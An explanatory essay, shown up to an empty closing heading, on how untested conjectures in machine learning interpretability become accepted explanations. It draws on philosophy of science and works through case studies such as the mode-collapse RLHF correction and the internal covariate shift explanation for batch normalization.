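# How informal conjectures become accepted explanations in machine learning interpretability

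## What separates a conjecture from a tested explanation?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what goes on inside trained neural networks. An informal conjecture is an explanation first proposed without a test that could have refuted it, often outside reviewed papers. An accepted explanation is one that researchers state without hedging, build methods on or teach as known. Many of the explanations interpretability researchers now use began as conjectures in a talk, a blog post or the closing pages of a paper. Some later passed hard tests, but others became accepted before anyone had run an experiment that could have counted against them.

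### What there is to explain

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier the input numbers are the brightness values of the pixels, and the output numbers are scores for labels such as "boat" or "dog". In a language model the input stands for a stretch of text, and the output gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. The calculation runs through a series of stages called layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron is a single unit that outputs one number for each input. In a common simple design, that number is

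*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

where the *x*'s are the numbers coming in from the layer before, the *w*'s are weights, and *b* is a constant. The result *a* is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of such numbers across a layer, and they say that a neuron "fires" on an input when its activation is high.

Training a network usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones on a large set of examples. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, the engineers who train a network can read every weight and recompute every activation and still not know why it labels a photograph of a ferry "boat".

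Explaining a network means describing, in terms a person can follow, what its numbers represent and how it turns input into output. Researchers usually describe networks in terms of features, which are properties of the input that they think the network represents, such as a curved edge or a text being in French. A feature sometimes seems to match one neuron, but researchers often look for it as a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted sum over many neurons that rises when the property is present. A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together carry out some computation. For example, features for hulls and masts might both feed into a feature for boats.

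### Observation, explanation and test

In a hypothetical case, a researcher runs ten thousand holiday photographs through an image classifier, sorts them by how strongly they activate neuron 417, and finds that eighteen of the top twenty show boats.

Suppose a researcher finds that neuron 417 in an image network responds to twenty holiday photographs of boats. This is an observation, and anyone with the same network and photographs can repeat it. "Neuron 417 detects boats" is an explanation, and it goes further because it also covers photographs that nobody has run through the network yet. Other explanations fit the same twenty photographs. Boats in holiday photographs are usually on the water, so the neuron might respond to open water, a flat horizon, or something white on something blue.

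More pictures from the same collection will not help much in telling whether neuron 417 detects boats or open water. If nine in ten of the photographs with open water also contain a boat, a neuron that responds only to water would have about eighteen pictures with boats in its top twenty, which is what the researcher saw. If she had required more than half of the twenty to show boats, a water detector would have failed that test less than once in a hundred thousand tries.

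A decisive test is an experiment whose result depends on whether the explanation or a named rival is true. For example, if the explanation is that a neuron responds to boats and the rival is that it responds to open water, the researcher needs photographs of boats out of the water and of open water without boats.

| Photographs | Activation if the neuron responds to boats | Activation if it responds to open water |
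|---|---|---|
| Boats at sea | high | high |
| Boats on trailers | high | low |
| Empty sea | low | high |
| Neither boats nor water | low | low |

Only the cases of boats on trailers and empty sea can separate the boat explanation from the water explanation. They could also rule out both, since a neuron that fires on boats at sea and on nothing else in the table responds to the combination. Even a result that favors boats over water leaves other explanations possible, so a test is decisive only against the alternatives the researcher had in mind when she designed it. One alternative is that there is nothing to explain. Testing it requires a null model, a comparison case such as an untrained network in which the claimed structure should be absent.

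Knowing what a neuron responds to does not establish how the network uses it. Suppose a researcher claims that a network uses neuron 417 to label boats. The label might instead depend on other neurons whose activity rises and falls with 417's. Recording neuron 417's responses to more images cannot distinguish these explanations, so the researcher has to ablate the neuron (switch it off) and check whether the network still labels boats correctly.

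### What makes a test worth passing

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must risk refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he was struck early on by the contrast between Einstein and the psychoanalysts Freud and Adler. General relativity implied that light bends towards heavy bodies, which seemed very improbable under Newtonian physics, and Eddington's observations of 1919 could have contradicted it. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would contradict psychoanalysis. He called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation is incompatible with it, and he held that observations support a theory only when they are made as attempts to refute it, with the criteria of refutation "laid down beforehand". For neuron 417, that means writing down which activations would refute the boat explanation before running the trailer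 photographs through the model. A researcher who skips this step can always reinterpret unfavourable results afterwards by saying that the neuron detects "boats in use".

A claim can be falsifiable, though, without anyone having tried to falsify it. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, judges a test by what it could have found. Her minimal requirement, in *Severe Testing* (2019), is that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people keep it when little or nothing has been done that would have refuted it. According to *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025), data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that it passes a test that probably would have found it false, or flawed in some specific way, "just if it is". Those last words rule out a test that fails everything as well as one that passes everything. The blog post *Insevere tests and pseudoscience*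 (Error Statistics, 2012) gives the example of a bank "stress test" that no bank had much chance of failing. The twenty holiday photographs were a test of that kind. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2022) also separates well-tested claims from probable ones. This distinction matters for interpretability because an experienced researcher may have sound reasons to bet on boats before testing anything, even though the claim is still, in Mayo's phrase, "terribly tested".

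Refutation is seldom conclusive in practice. Popper himself allowed that one conflicting observation is never enough to overturn a theory, since the observation may be wrong. Mayo (2010) lists three further obstacles. A prediction may fail because some side assumption is false, a difficulty that philosophers name after the physicist Pierre Duhem. Many hypotheses give only probabilities, so no single result contradicts them outright. And refuting a hypothesis does not supply a better explanation. If neuron 417 does not activate on the trailer photographs, the boats may have been too small in the frame. If ablating it changes nothing, other neurons may have compensated. Researchers can check such assumptions separately, for instance by confirming that the network still labels the boats on trailers as boats.

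### A scale for acceptance

How well researchers have tested a claim is different from how firmly they believe it. Latour and Woolgar (1979) provide a scale for firmness of belief in *Laboratory Life*, which draws on the two years Bruno Latour spent observing a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California in the 1970s. They sorted the sentences in the laboratory's papers and conversations into five types, by how much qualification surrounds the basic claim. A qualification, which they called a "modality", could be a "maybe", a remark on the evidence, or a reference to whoever reported the result. The table applies their types to the invented neuron.

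| Type | What marks it | The claim about neuron 417 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conjecture, common at the end of papers and in private talk | "Perhaps neuron 417 has something to do with boats." |
| 2 | A claim with remarks on how much evidence there is | "There is some evidence that neuron 417 detects boats, but nobody has tried boats on land." |
| 3 | A claim inside a statement about its source or standing | "An earlier study reported that neuron 417 detects boats." |
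| 4 | The bare claim, as in a textbook | "Neuron 417 detects boats." |
| 5 | Taken for granted, so that nobody states it | "We used neuron 417 to pick out the boat photographs." |

A claim can move from the top of that table to the bottom without any new evidence, such as a photograph of a trailer. Moving from type 3 to type 4 only requires deleting a few words.

Latour and Woolgar examined the 53 papers that cited one of the laboratory's articles between 1974 and 1977. The article concluded that a synthetic version of a hormone had the same effect in rats as the natural one. By their count, 31 of the papers stated this conclusion as fact in their introductions, four reported new data that confirmed it, and one questioned a measurement. Most of the citations therefore made the claim more accepted without adding evidence for it. The original article did contain an experiment, so the claim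 was not necessarily weak, but a citation count is a poor guide to how often anyone has checked a claim.

Accepted claims can also become open questions. In one conversation, a scientist described an assay, and a colleague objected that he might only be measuring melatonin. The objection called into question an assumption so settled that nobody had voiced it. In another, a researcher asked whether anyone had found a certain hormone in tumour cells. A colleague had seen it in some conference abstracts, "presented as a well-known fact", but was not sure that the work behind them included a direct test. The researcher suggested trying it in the following Monday's assay.

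Latour and Woolgar admit that the scale has a weakness, because a claim's wording does not determine its status. A reference after a claim, for example, may remind readers that particular people made it and could be wrong, or it may support what would otherwise look like a bare assertion. Someone tracing a claim therefore has to read each sentence in context rather than just count words like "maybe".

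### From journal to textbook

The microbiologist Ludwik Fleck described a similar hardening more than forty years before *Laboratory Life*, by comparing kinds of publication. His 1935 book *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* took the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis, as its main case. *The Philosophical Works of Ludwik Fleck and Their Potential Meaning* (Stuckey, Heering and colleagues, 2014) summarises the stages. Journal articles present new knowledge while it is still flexible, along with the arguments and proofs. Handbooks present, in a firmer form, what a field's general experts regard as tested and accepted. Popular science leaves out the proofs and takes an even more certain tone.

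The step into the handbook is the most relevant one for conjectures. Mößner (2011), in *Thought Styles and Paradigms*, explains that, for Fleck, scientists discuss ideas in journals until the resulting opinion belongs to no single author, and the handbook then presents it as the community's own. Fleck's book mentions textbooks only in passing, but he gave them a larger role in a 1936 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* quotes his claim there that the textbook "changes the subjective judgment of an author into a proven fact". Fleck added that future scientists first meet their subject in popular works, where "it seems that" has already become "it is a fact that", so they see the hedged version later, if at all.

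Fleck also compared Wassermann's papers with his later memories. The research had been winding and partly accidental, but fifteen years later Wassermann remembered it as a straight path to its goal. Dated documents are therefore better evidence than recollection for a history of what people had tested about a conjecture, and when.

Fleck drew a much stronger conclusion, that science contains no objective picture of the world, and Latour and Woolgar likewise described facts as things that scientists construct. Their account of how people stop questioning a claim does not depend on this view. A reader can use it and still think that neuron 417 either responds to boats or does not.

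### Signs that a claim has been accepted

Interpretability has few handbooks. Review articles, tutorials, lecture courses and software take their place. These usually carry dates, so one can look through them for signs of when an explanation became accepted.

The clearest sign that a conjecture has become accepted is that later papers cite it as shown when the original paper said only that it "may" be true. This is only suspicious if no new evidence arrived in between. A second sign is that people use a method that makes sense only if the claim is true. Latour and Woolgar noted that an established fact may become the basis for a piece of equipment, and Fleck thought that instruments steer their users' thinking along the lines of the ideas built into them. In machine learning, the equipment is mostly code. A program that counts boats by reading neuron 417 relies on the boat explanation, and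 people can use it without ever having heard of the holiday photographs. People sometimes build on a claim without being sure of it, so it matters whether they report their results as conditional on it. The last sign is that the claim appears in teaching material. Teachers simplify, so an unhedged sentence in a beginner's tutorial is weaker evidence of acceptance than the same sentence in a review for specialists.

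None of these signs bears on whether the claim is true. Popper compared the way scientists accept a report of an observation to a jury's verdict, which the court treats as fact although it "need not be true merely because the jury has accepted it". A verdict that rests on thin evidence may also be correct. Error Statistics' *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) says that asserting a claim found by searching data for a pattern might be right, but "right for the wrong reason". If someone runs the trailer photographs and neuron 417 fires on every boat and does not fire on the empty sea, then the people teaching the boat explanation were right about boats versus water, even though they had relied on twenty pictures that a water detector would have picked out just as well.

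## Where do interpretability conjectures first appear, and who checks them?

Ideas in interpretability often circulate in talks before anyone writes them down. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three claims about how image networks work. Chris Olah had already presented them in a keynote at a 2019 workshop, and less formally at two AI institutes, a neuroscience centre and a private meeting. Some listeners objected. In the essay, the team thanks the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about not using a standard method from his field. But readers learn of such objections only if the speaker reports them. Once an idea is in writing, how much it gets checked depends on where it appears.

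### From talks to reviewed papers

*Zoom In* came out in Distill, an online machine learning journal that stopped taking submissions in 2021. An editor assessed an ordinary Distill article before it went to outside peer review, which could take months. Distill published the reviews with the article, and readers could then raise further problems on a public issue tracker. If an author ignored a serious problem, the editors could show it in the article's margin.

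The Circuits thread, the Distill series that included *Zoom In*, had a lighter check. Distill asked readers to treat the thread's articles as "early stage exploratory research". Researchers proposed articles in an open Slack channel, and previous contributors to the thread decided which to include. An uninvolved editor stepped in only if those contributors disagreed. Distill also invited critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields, though some of it was more friendly than critical. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, two neuroscientists noted a "striking parallel" between one article's finding and the way pathways separate in the brain.

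Several of the thread's researchers later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, another AI company, and started the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.) No journal editor decides what goes on the site, but the team has asked outside researchers to comment on some of its longer papers and printed the comments below the text. The team also posts short informal updates. *Circuits Updates* (2024) and *Circuits Updates* (2026) open with the same notice, in which the team asks readers to treat the contents like "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" in a lab meeting, not as a finished paper. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted the format and added a blunter warning: "We expect to be wrong about at least some of the things in here!"

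Teams sometimes use these updates to check each other's work. In January 2024 Anthropic's team proposed "ghost grads", a change to how sparse autoencoders are trained. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Some items usually end up "dead", meaning the autoencoder never uses them, and ghost grads adds a term to the training objective to revive them. DeepMind's team repeated the work and found that ghost grads did worse than resampling, an existing remedy that resets the dead items. When they scaled the extra term by the share of items that were dead, the two methods performed about equally well, and the team kept using resampling. A competing company thus gave an unreviewed idea a fair test against the alternative. This was easier because both teams trained the same kind of network and could compare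 methods numerically, whereas a conjecture about what a feature means seldom comes with such a measure.

LessWrong is a public discussion forum that many AI safety researchers use, and the Alignment Forum is a smaller companion site for specialists. Anyone can comment on a LessWrong post within minutes, and readers vote posts and comments up or down. Nobody is required to check a post, so it may get expert criticism on its first day or never. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also used a forum post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, to announce that it was turning away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks.

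Reviewed conferences and journals are slower, but reviewers must read the work critically before it appears. Some workshops also review papers, while others only invite speakers. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the specialist conferences for research on language models, but much of the best-known interpretability work of the early 2020s was published elsewhere.

### Two communities and one word

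Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that by 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of what neural language models represent. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the main ACL conference added a track for interpretability in 2020.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the Circuits thread, which was about image networks. At the time, researchers usually explained an image classifier by highlighting the pixels that mattered most to its output, a method called saliency, but they had begun to doubt that it worked. Olah wanted a name that would distinguish his team's work from this approach, and within computer vision the work was different. But when the team turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had already been studying them for years with similar methods.

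A second, later community of interpretability researchers came mostly from outside NLP, and some came from outside machine learning. Many thought that language models might come to threaten human survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they shared most of their findings on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because it might help companies build dangerous systems faster. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed, and its members may have read the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

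Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings of "mechanistic". The examples below apply them to the invented neuron 417, which might detect boats.

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside the network | Ablating neuron 417 and tracing how the "boat" score changes |
| Broad technical | Any description of a network's internals | Recording neuron 417's activation on holiday photographs |
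| Narrow cultural | Anything from the mechanistic interpretability community | Any study of neuron 417 by a member, whatever the method |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research on AI | Highlighting the pixels behind the label "boat" |

A reader who has the first meaning in mind will assume that a "mechanistic" paper tests a causal claim, when it may only report recorded activations. The cultural meanings also produce odd classifications. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, counted activation patching as mechanistic. This technique copies activations from one run of a network into another to see what changes in the output. But he did not count the 2022 paper he credited with the technique as mechanistic. Two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

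Misattributions like this were common. Popular guides often began their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers had little reason to look further back. Annoyed NLP researchers complained on X that others were reinventing their tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, that work included direct precedents and better baselines.

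Losing track of earlier criticisms harms the testing of conjectures more than failing to credit earlier work does. NLP researchers had relied heavily on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. By 2019 they had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random lists of numbers than from a trained network. A successful probe was therefore weak evidence that the network had learned the property. Researchers responded by adding proper baselines and, by 2021, by intervening on the network to test whether it used the information the probe had found.

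Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer tools have the same weakness as older ones. Their examples are sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, a method for reading a provisional prediction out of a model's middle layers. In 2024 researchers were calling for causal tests of sparse autoencoders, much as others had for probes a few years earlier. The newer community also faced many of the objections that critics had already raised against explaining a language model one neuron at a time.

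*Mechanistic?* does not count how many papers overlooked earlier work, and its evidence for the quarrel is mostly tweets. Both authors had also published in the literature that they say others ignored. But they also credit the newer community with much of the field's recent growth, and with using causal tests more often than earlier work had to support claims about attention (the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words to draw on). Their dates for the criticisms of probing are easy to check, and these alone show that people in the 2020s were proposing tools whose main weakness was already in print.

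### The mode collapse correction

A premise can also go unchecked when everyone reads the same forum. One well-documented case happened on LessWrong, among many of the same people. It concerned a language model's behavior, and nobody involved was looking at the model's internals, so it is not interpretability in the strict sense.

In November 2022, a researcher at the AI company Conjecture, writing as janus, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post described how text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model, kept giving nearly the same output where an older model, davinci, gave varied ones. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there was no one answer, and it often assigned a probability above 99% to a single option for the next piece of text. When janus asked for a random whole number up to 100, davinci's choices were spread fairly evenly, slightly favoring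 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, made the output incoherent before it became varied.

The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* ended with "due to RLHF". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model generates outputs, a scoring system fitted to people's judgments rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Conjecture's copy of the post is dated 8 November, and on 19 November janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A side note in an OpenAI blog post described the method for its public models as "similar but slightly different". OpenAI then released the details, which a commenter summarised below the correction. The company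 had fine-tuned the model on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. A model trained this way learns to imitate a fixed set of examples, without having its own outputs scored during training.

On Latour and Woolgar's scale, "text-davinci-002 is an RLHF model" had become a type 5 statement, one that people build on without stating it as a claim. The author, janus, could not remember how that had happened, but had talked to dozens of people over several months about odd behaviour "due to RLHF" and had perhaps mistaken the lack of contradiction for confirmation. In the post, janus even thanks people at Anthropic and OpenAI for discussions. RLHF was also an attractive explanation because rewarding high-scoring outputs should make outputs less varied.

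The post was corrected before it had much time to spread the mistake. LessWrong lists about fifty posts and comments that link to it, but only four predate the correction, and two of those are copies of the same weekly digest. The mistake had already appeared in tweets, another LessWrong post and at least one article before janus repeated it. Janus called this a "misinformation cascade" that the post had contributed to. Even after the correction, a forum commenter cited the post as evidence about RLHF, and someone else had to point out the error.

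This removed text-davinci-002 as direct evidence that RLHF narrows a model's outputs, but it did not refute the idea. The post had other examples, including one that Paul Christiano recalled from his time at OpenAI. His team had accidentally trained a model too hard to maximize a measure of positive sentiment, and it ended up steering every story towards a wedding party. RLHF might also have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI told a commenter that the highly rated outputs it was trained on came from "a mix of previously trained models", and if RLHF had shaped some of those, text-davinci-002 could have learned to produce similarly narrow outputs.

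In March 2023 a follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, measured how concentrated the models' output probabilities were and found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model. A reader commented that they had the opposite impression from working with samples, and ranked text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, as the least varied. A commenter on the correction had already explained that OpenAI's models could not settle the question because nobody outside the company knew what data had gone into them. Someone would have to train several models by different methods on known data. A more recent overview, *Generative AI mode collapse*, nonetheless states as fact that a severe loss of diversity is a side effect of methods like RLHF.

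A reviewer who asked for a source for the training method might have found OpenAI's side note, but nobody on the forum was responsible for asking. Once the error came out, though, the forum dealt with it quickly. The correction took eleven days and appears at the top of the original post, and janus wrote the second post just to draw attention to it. The body of the original post still uses "RLHF" throughout, with a request that readers mentally replace it with "mystery method".

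### Is the field "pre-paradigmatic"?

Checking a claim also requires some agreement about what counts as a good result, and *Zoom In* said that interpretability had none. The essay compared the field, as others have since, to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic science, in which researchers do not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results.

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field already has a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of mind through artificial neural networks. The ideas that a network represents things and can spread a representation over many neurons come from those fields, as do the methods. Hubel and Wiesel looked for the images that most excited neurons in living brains in 1959, and neuroscientists were switching off parts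 of brains long before anyone ablated an artificial neuron. On this view, interpretability researchers were slow to use this earlier work. They began to see polysemantic neurons, which respond to several inputs that look unrelated, as a serious obstacle around 2018, while neuroscientists had been discussing "mixed selectivity" since perhaps 1998.

Sharkey thinks the field also inherited its standards. He writes that in both fields, showing that a neuron appears to be involved in an interesting representation might count as a legitimate contribution. If so, the standard is low enough that the twenty holiday photographs of boats would meet it.

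Commenters challenged the argument on several grounds. One with a background in neuroscience objected that nearly every science works by turning something up or down to see what happens, so the use of ablation is not evidence of a special link to neuroscience. Adam Shai guessed that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" mostly mean that the field has no good paradigm, and asked what difference the label would make to a working researcher. Sharkey replied that he was not sure it made much. He had already conceded in the post that the question was partly subjective, and that someone who saw the field as a branch of machine learning could validly call it pre-paradigmatic.

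Shai's reading matches an earlier post, *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, which includes a joke about a researcher studying an unknown quantity in a physical system. The quantity rises when the system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher decides that it "must be polysemantic". The quantity is entropy, which a physicist would recognize as a single property. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated inputs could likewise be tracking a single property for which nobody has a concept yet. A list of the inputs that excite the neuron would not show whether it tracks one property or several.

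The harshest comment came from a reader who asked why the post left out almost all work on explainable AI from outside the author's circle. The reader also called it questionable that Olah's term had distanced his research from methods with known weaknesses, when mechanistic methods kept failing in the same ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe make a similar complaint. The reader's comment appears on LessWrong, but the Alignment Forum's page for the same post showed only three comments, from Shai, Sharkey and a user called TsviBT, so someone who followed only the specialist site could have missed the outsider's objection.

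### The case for publishing informally, and the case against

When Distill's editors stopped publishing after years of running the journal, they argued that most papers would be better off self-published (Distill, 2021). Self-publication is fast, and authors who want comments from colleagues have more reason to seek them quickly than overworked reviewers have to provide them. The audience for most papers is a handful of researchers, the same people an editor would ask to review them. The editors also doubted that routine review catches many errors. In their experience, reviewers put in far more effort when they were publicly discussing a paper that mattered to the field. The editors were volunteers who described themselves as burnt out, and they reported their experience without giving error rates, but few people in machine learning had tried as hard to make a journal work.

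Researchers also use informal series to report results that might otherwise go unpublished. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues published DeepMind's disappointing findings on sparse autoencoders as a set of notes that they did not think suited a paper. Anthropic's June 2026 update describes a new kind of sparse autoencoder that summarises a whole turn of conversation at once, and reports that it picked out a given turn from ten correctly 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the standard kind.

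Olah and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that a strong claim can be worth stating even if it may be false. Their example is the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Popper would have agreed with their argument, since a bold claim gives other people something definite to refute. But this helps only if someone attempts the refutation, and nobody is obliged to do that when a claim is posted on a website.

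Distill's editors conceded that journal review can keep out results that do not replicate and push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism. The two communities studying language models went without that push for years. Personal ties make the problem worse. Distill (2018) reported that so many people in the field knew each other that the editors often had to bring in independent outsiders to handle papers, a safeguard that is missing when an author asks friends for comments on a draft.

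The warnings on informal work are also easily lost when others use the results. In a real lab meeting, the listeners know the speaker and can ask how sure she is. Anthropic's notice is at the top of a web page, and it doesn't accompany a result from further down the page when a researcher cites that result or builds it into a program.

Peer review doesn't guarantee that a conjecture has been well tested. Reviewed conferences accepted early papers on probing before anyone insisted on proper baselines. But the conferences did provide a shared literature where later authors and reviewers could find the criticism. Some interpretability researchers have since moved towards that model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which has co-authors from Anthropic, DeepMind and several universities, set out the field's agenda in a reviewed journal. Neuronpedia,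 a platform for sharing interpretability research, describes a joint project of five organisations in which four teams divided the work of training and comparing eleven versions of one circuit-tracing tool.

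## How did "internal covariate shift" become the reason given for batch normalization?

Batch normalization makes neural networks train faster. Ioffe and Szegedy, two researchers at Google, introduced it in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and credited its success to a reduction in what they called "internal covariate shift". This explanation was untested, but the paper passed peer review at a leading conference. The method worked, and within months other researchers were repeating the explanation as common knowledge. Three years later, a team at MIT tested the explanation directly, and their results contradicted it.

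### What the method does

Training aims to lower the loss, which measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a tiny change in each weight. It then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate controls how far they move. A high learning rate speeds up training, but if it is too high, the weights overshoot and can grow without limit.

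Batch normalization adds a calculation inside the network. Take one neuron, and let *x*₁ to *x*ₘ be its weighted sums for the *m* examples in the batch, before the step that turns negative values into zero. The program computes their mean *μ* and their variance *σ*², and then

*x̂*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *ε*)

*y*ᵢ = *γx̂*ᵢ + *β*

where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a batch of four examples gives 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, the distances from it are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Dividing each distance by √5, about 2.24, gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A batch of 20, 40, 60 and 80 would have produced the same four numbers, so multiplying all the neuron's weights by ten makes no difference to what comes out.

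The second line lets the network undo the first. Training adjusts *γ* and *β* along with the weights, and setting *γ* = 2.24 and *β* = 5 restores the original 2, 4, 6 and 8. After training, the program replaces the batch's mean and variance with fixed estimates from the training data, so that the label for one photograph does not depend on which other photographs are in the batch.

### The explanation from 2015

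Every training step changes a network's earlier layers, and with them the inputs to the later ones. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that the later layers must keep readjusting to these changes. Statisticians already used "covariate shift" for a related problem, in which a system trained on one range of inputs has to work on another. Ioffe and Szegedy extended the idea to the layers inside a network, defining internal covariate shift as "the change in the distribution of network activations" caused by changes in the network's parameters during training. They expected batch normalization to speed up training by holding the mean and variance of those activations steady.

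Batch normalization cut the number of training steps Google's Inception network needed to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 31 million to 13.3 million. Adding a learning rate five times higher and several other changes to the training cut it to 2.1 million. Without batch normalization, the same increase in learning rate made the network's parameters overflow. However, these results don't distinguish between possible reasons for the improvement.

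The evidence for internal covariate shift as the explanation was much weaker. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to read handwritten digits and plotted how the inputs to one "typical" neuron in its last hidden layer changed during training. The inputs shifted a lot without batch normalization and were much steadier with it. Some of that steadiness was guaranteed, because the formula fixes the mean and variance. The plot also could not show that steadier inputs were why the network learned faster, because the two networks also differed in everything else that batch normalization changes.

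Ioffe and Szegedy never said how to measure internal covariate shift. A distribution can move, widen or change shape, and there are many ways to turn such a change into one number. Without choosing one, nobody could work out how much shift batch normalization removed or how much faster training should get as a result, so it was hard to say what finding would have counted against the idea. The argument also has a gap. The next layer receives *y* = *γx̂* + *β*, not the normalized value *x̂*. Since training can change *γ* and *β* at every step, it can also change the mean and spread that normalization had just set.

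Ioffe and Szegedy were more cautious about internal covariate shift in their conclusion than in their abstract. In the abstract, which far more people read, they state as fact that the changing inputs to each layer slow training. In the conclusion, they call the idea a "premise" and suggest that removing the shift "may aid in training". They also label as conjecture a separate idea about how the method affects gradients.

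### "Well-known" in three months

Three months after the batch normalization paper appeared in February 2015, Noh, Hong and Han described a network that labels every pixel of an image in *Learning Deconvolution Network for Semantic Segmentation* (2015). They called it "well-known" that deep networks are very hard to optimize because of internal covariate shift, and cited only the February paper for this. They also found that their own network reached a poor solution without batch normalization, but this was more evidence that the method helped, and didn't test the explanation. The claim had moved most of the way from conjecture to textbook fact on Latour and Woolgar's scale, although the evidence for it was still a plot of one neuron.

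Others began to build on the idea. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with having "identified an important problem" and offers a different technique, which does not rely on batches. Its subtitle gives the goal as "removing internal covariate shift", which is worthwhile only if the shift does harm.

### The quarrel over alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google gave a talk at the NIPS conference on receiving an award for older work with Ben Recht. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said (Synced, 2017). Days later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they had used the word for a way of working that gets practical results, not as an insult. They complained that the field's understanding of its techniques was falling further behind its successes.

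Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, did take it as an insult, and thought it was wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before the theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. He compared keeping only to methods with a theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Researchers had once dropped neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because the mathematics offered no guarantees.

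The history in LeCun's reply is a good defence of using batch normalization without knowing why it works, but it does not support the internal covariate shift explanation, which the reply never mentions. An engineer can build steam engines without a theory of steam and admit to not having one. Batch normalization, however, was published with a theory, and people cited it as though someone had checked it.

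In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt accused machine learning papers of offering "speculation in the guise of explanations", which readers then trust because it appears in a scientific paper by people who seem to be experts. Internal covariate shift was their leading example. They could not find which measure of change Ioffe and Szegedy had in mind, and they traced the "well-known" sentence to Noh and his colleagues.

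Lipton and Steinhardt also objected to the name. In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Inside a network, the correct answer rarely stays the same. After an update to the earlier layers, the activations that used to come from a picture of a dog may come from a picture of a cat, so the correct answer for those activations has changed. The borrowed term made the idea sound more established than it was. By 2018, a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift" listed the batch normalization paper first.

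Steinhardt included his own papers in the criticism. In a 2017 paper, he had claimed that many dimensions and irrelevant features give an attacker more room to mislead a model, but he had run no experiment on the effect of dimension. In a 2015 paper, he had used an undefined notion of "coverage" to explain why a model's estimates were poor. He and Lipton wrote that, looking back, they had been "reticent to label a core part of the argument as speculative". As a better example, they cited the 2014 paper on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. The paper compares dropout to sexual reproduction at some length, but keeps the comparison in a section headed "Motivation", where readers were unlikely to mistake it for a finding.

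### Adding the shift back in

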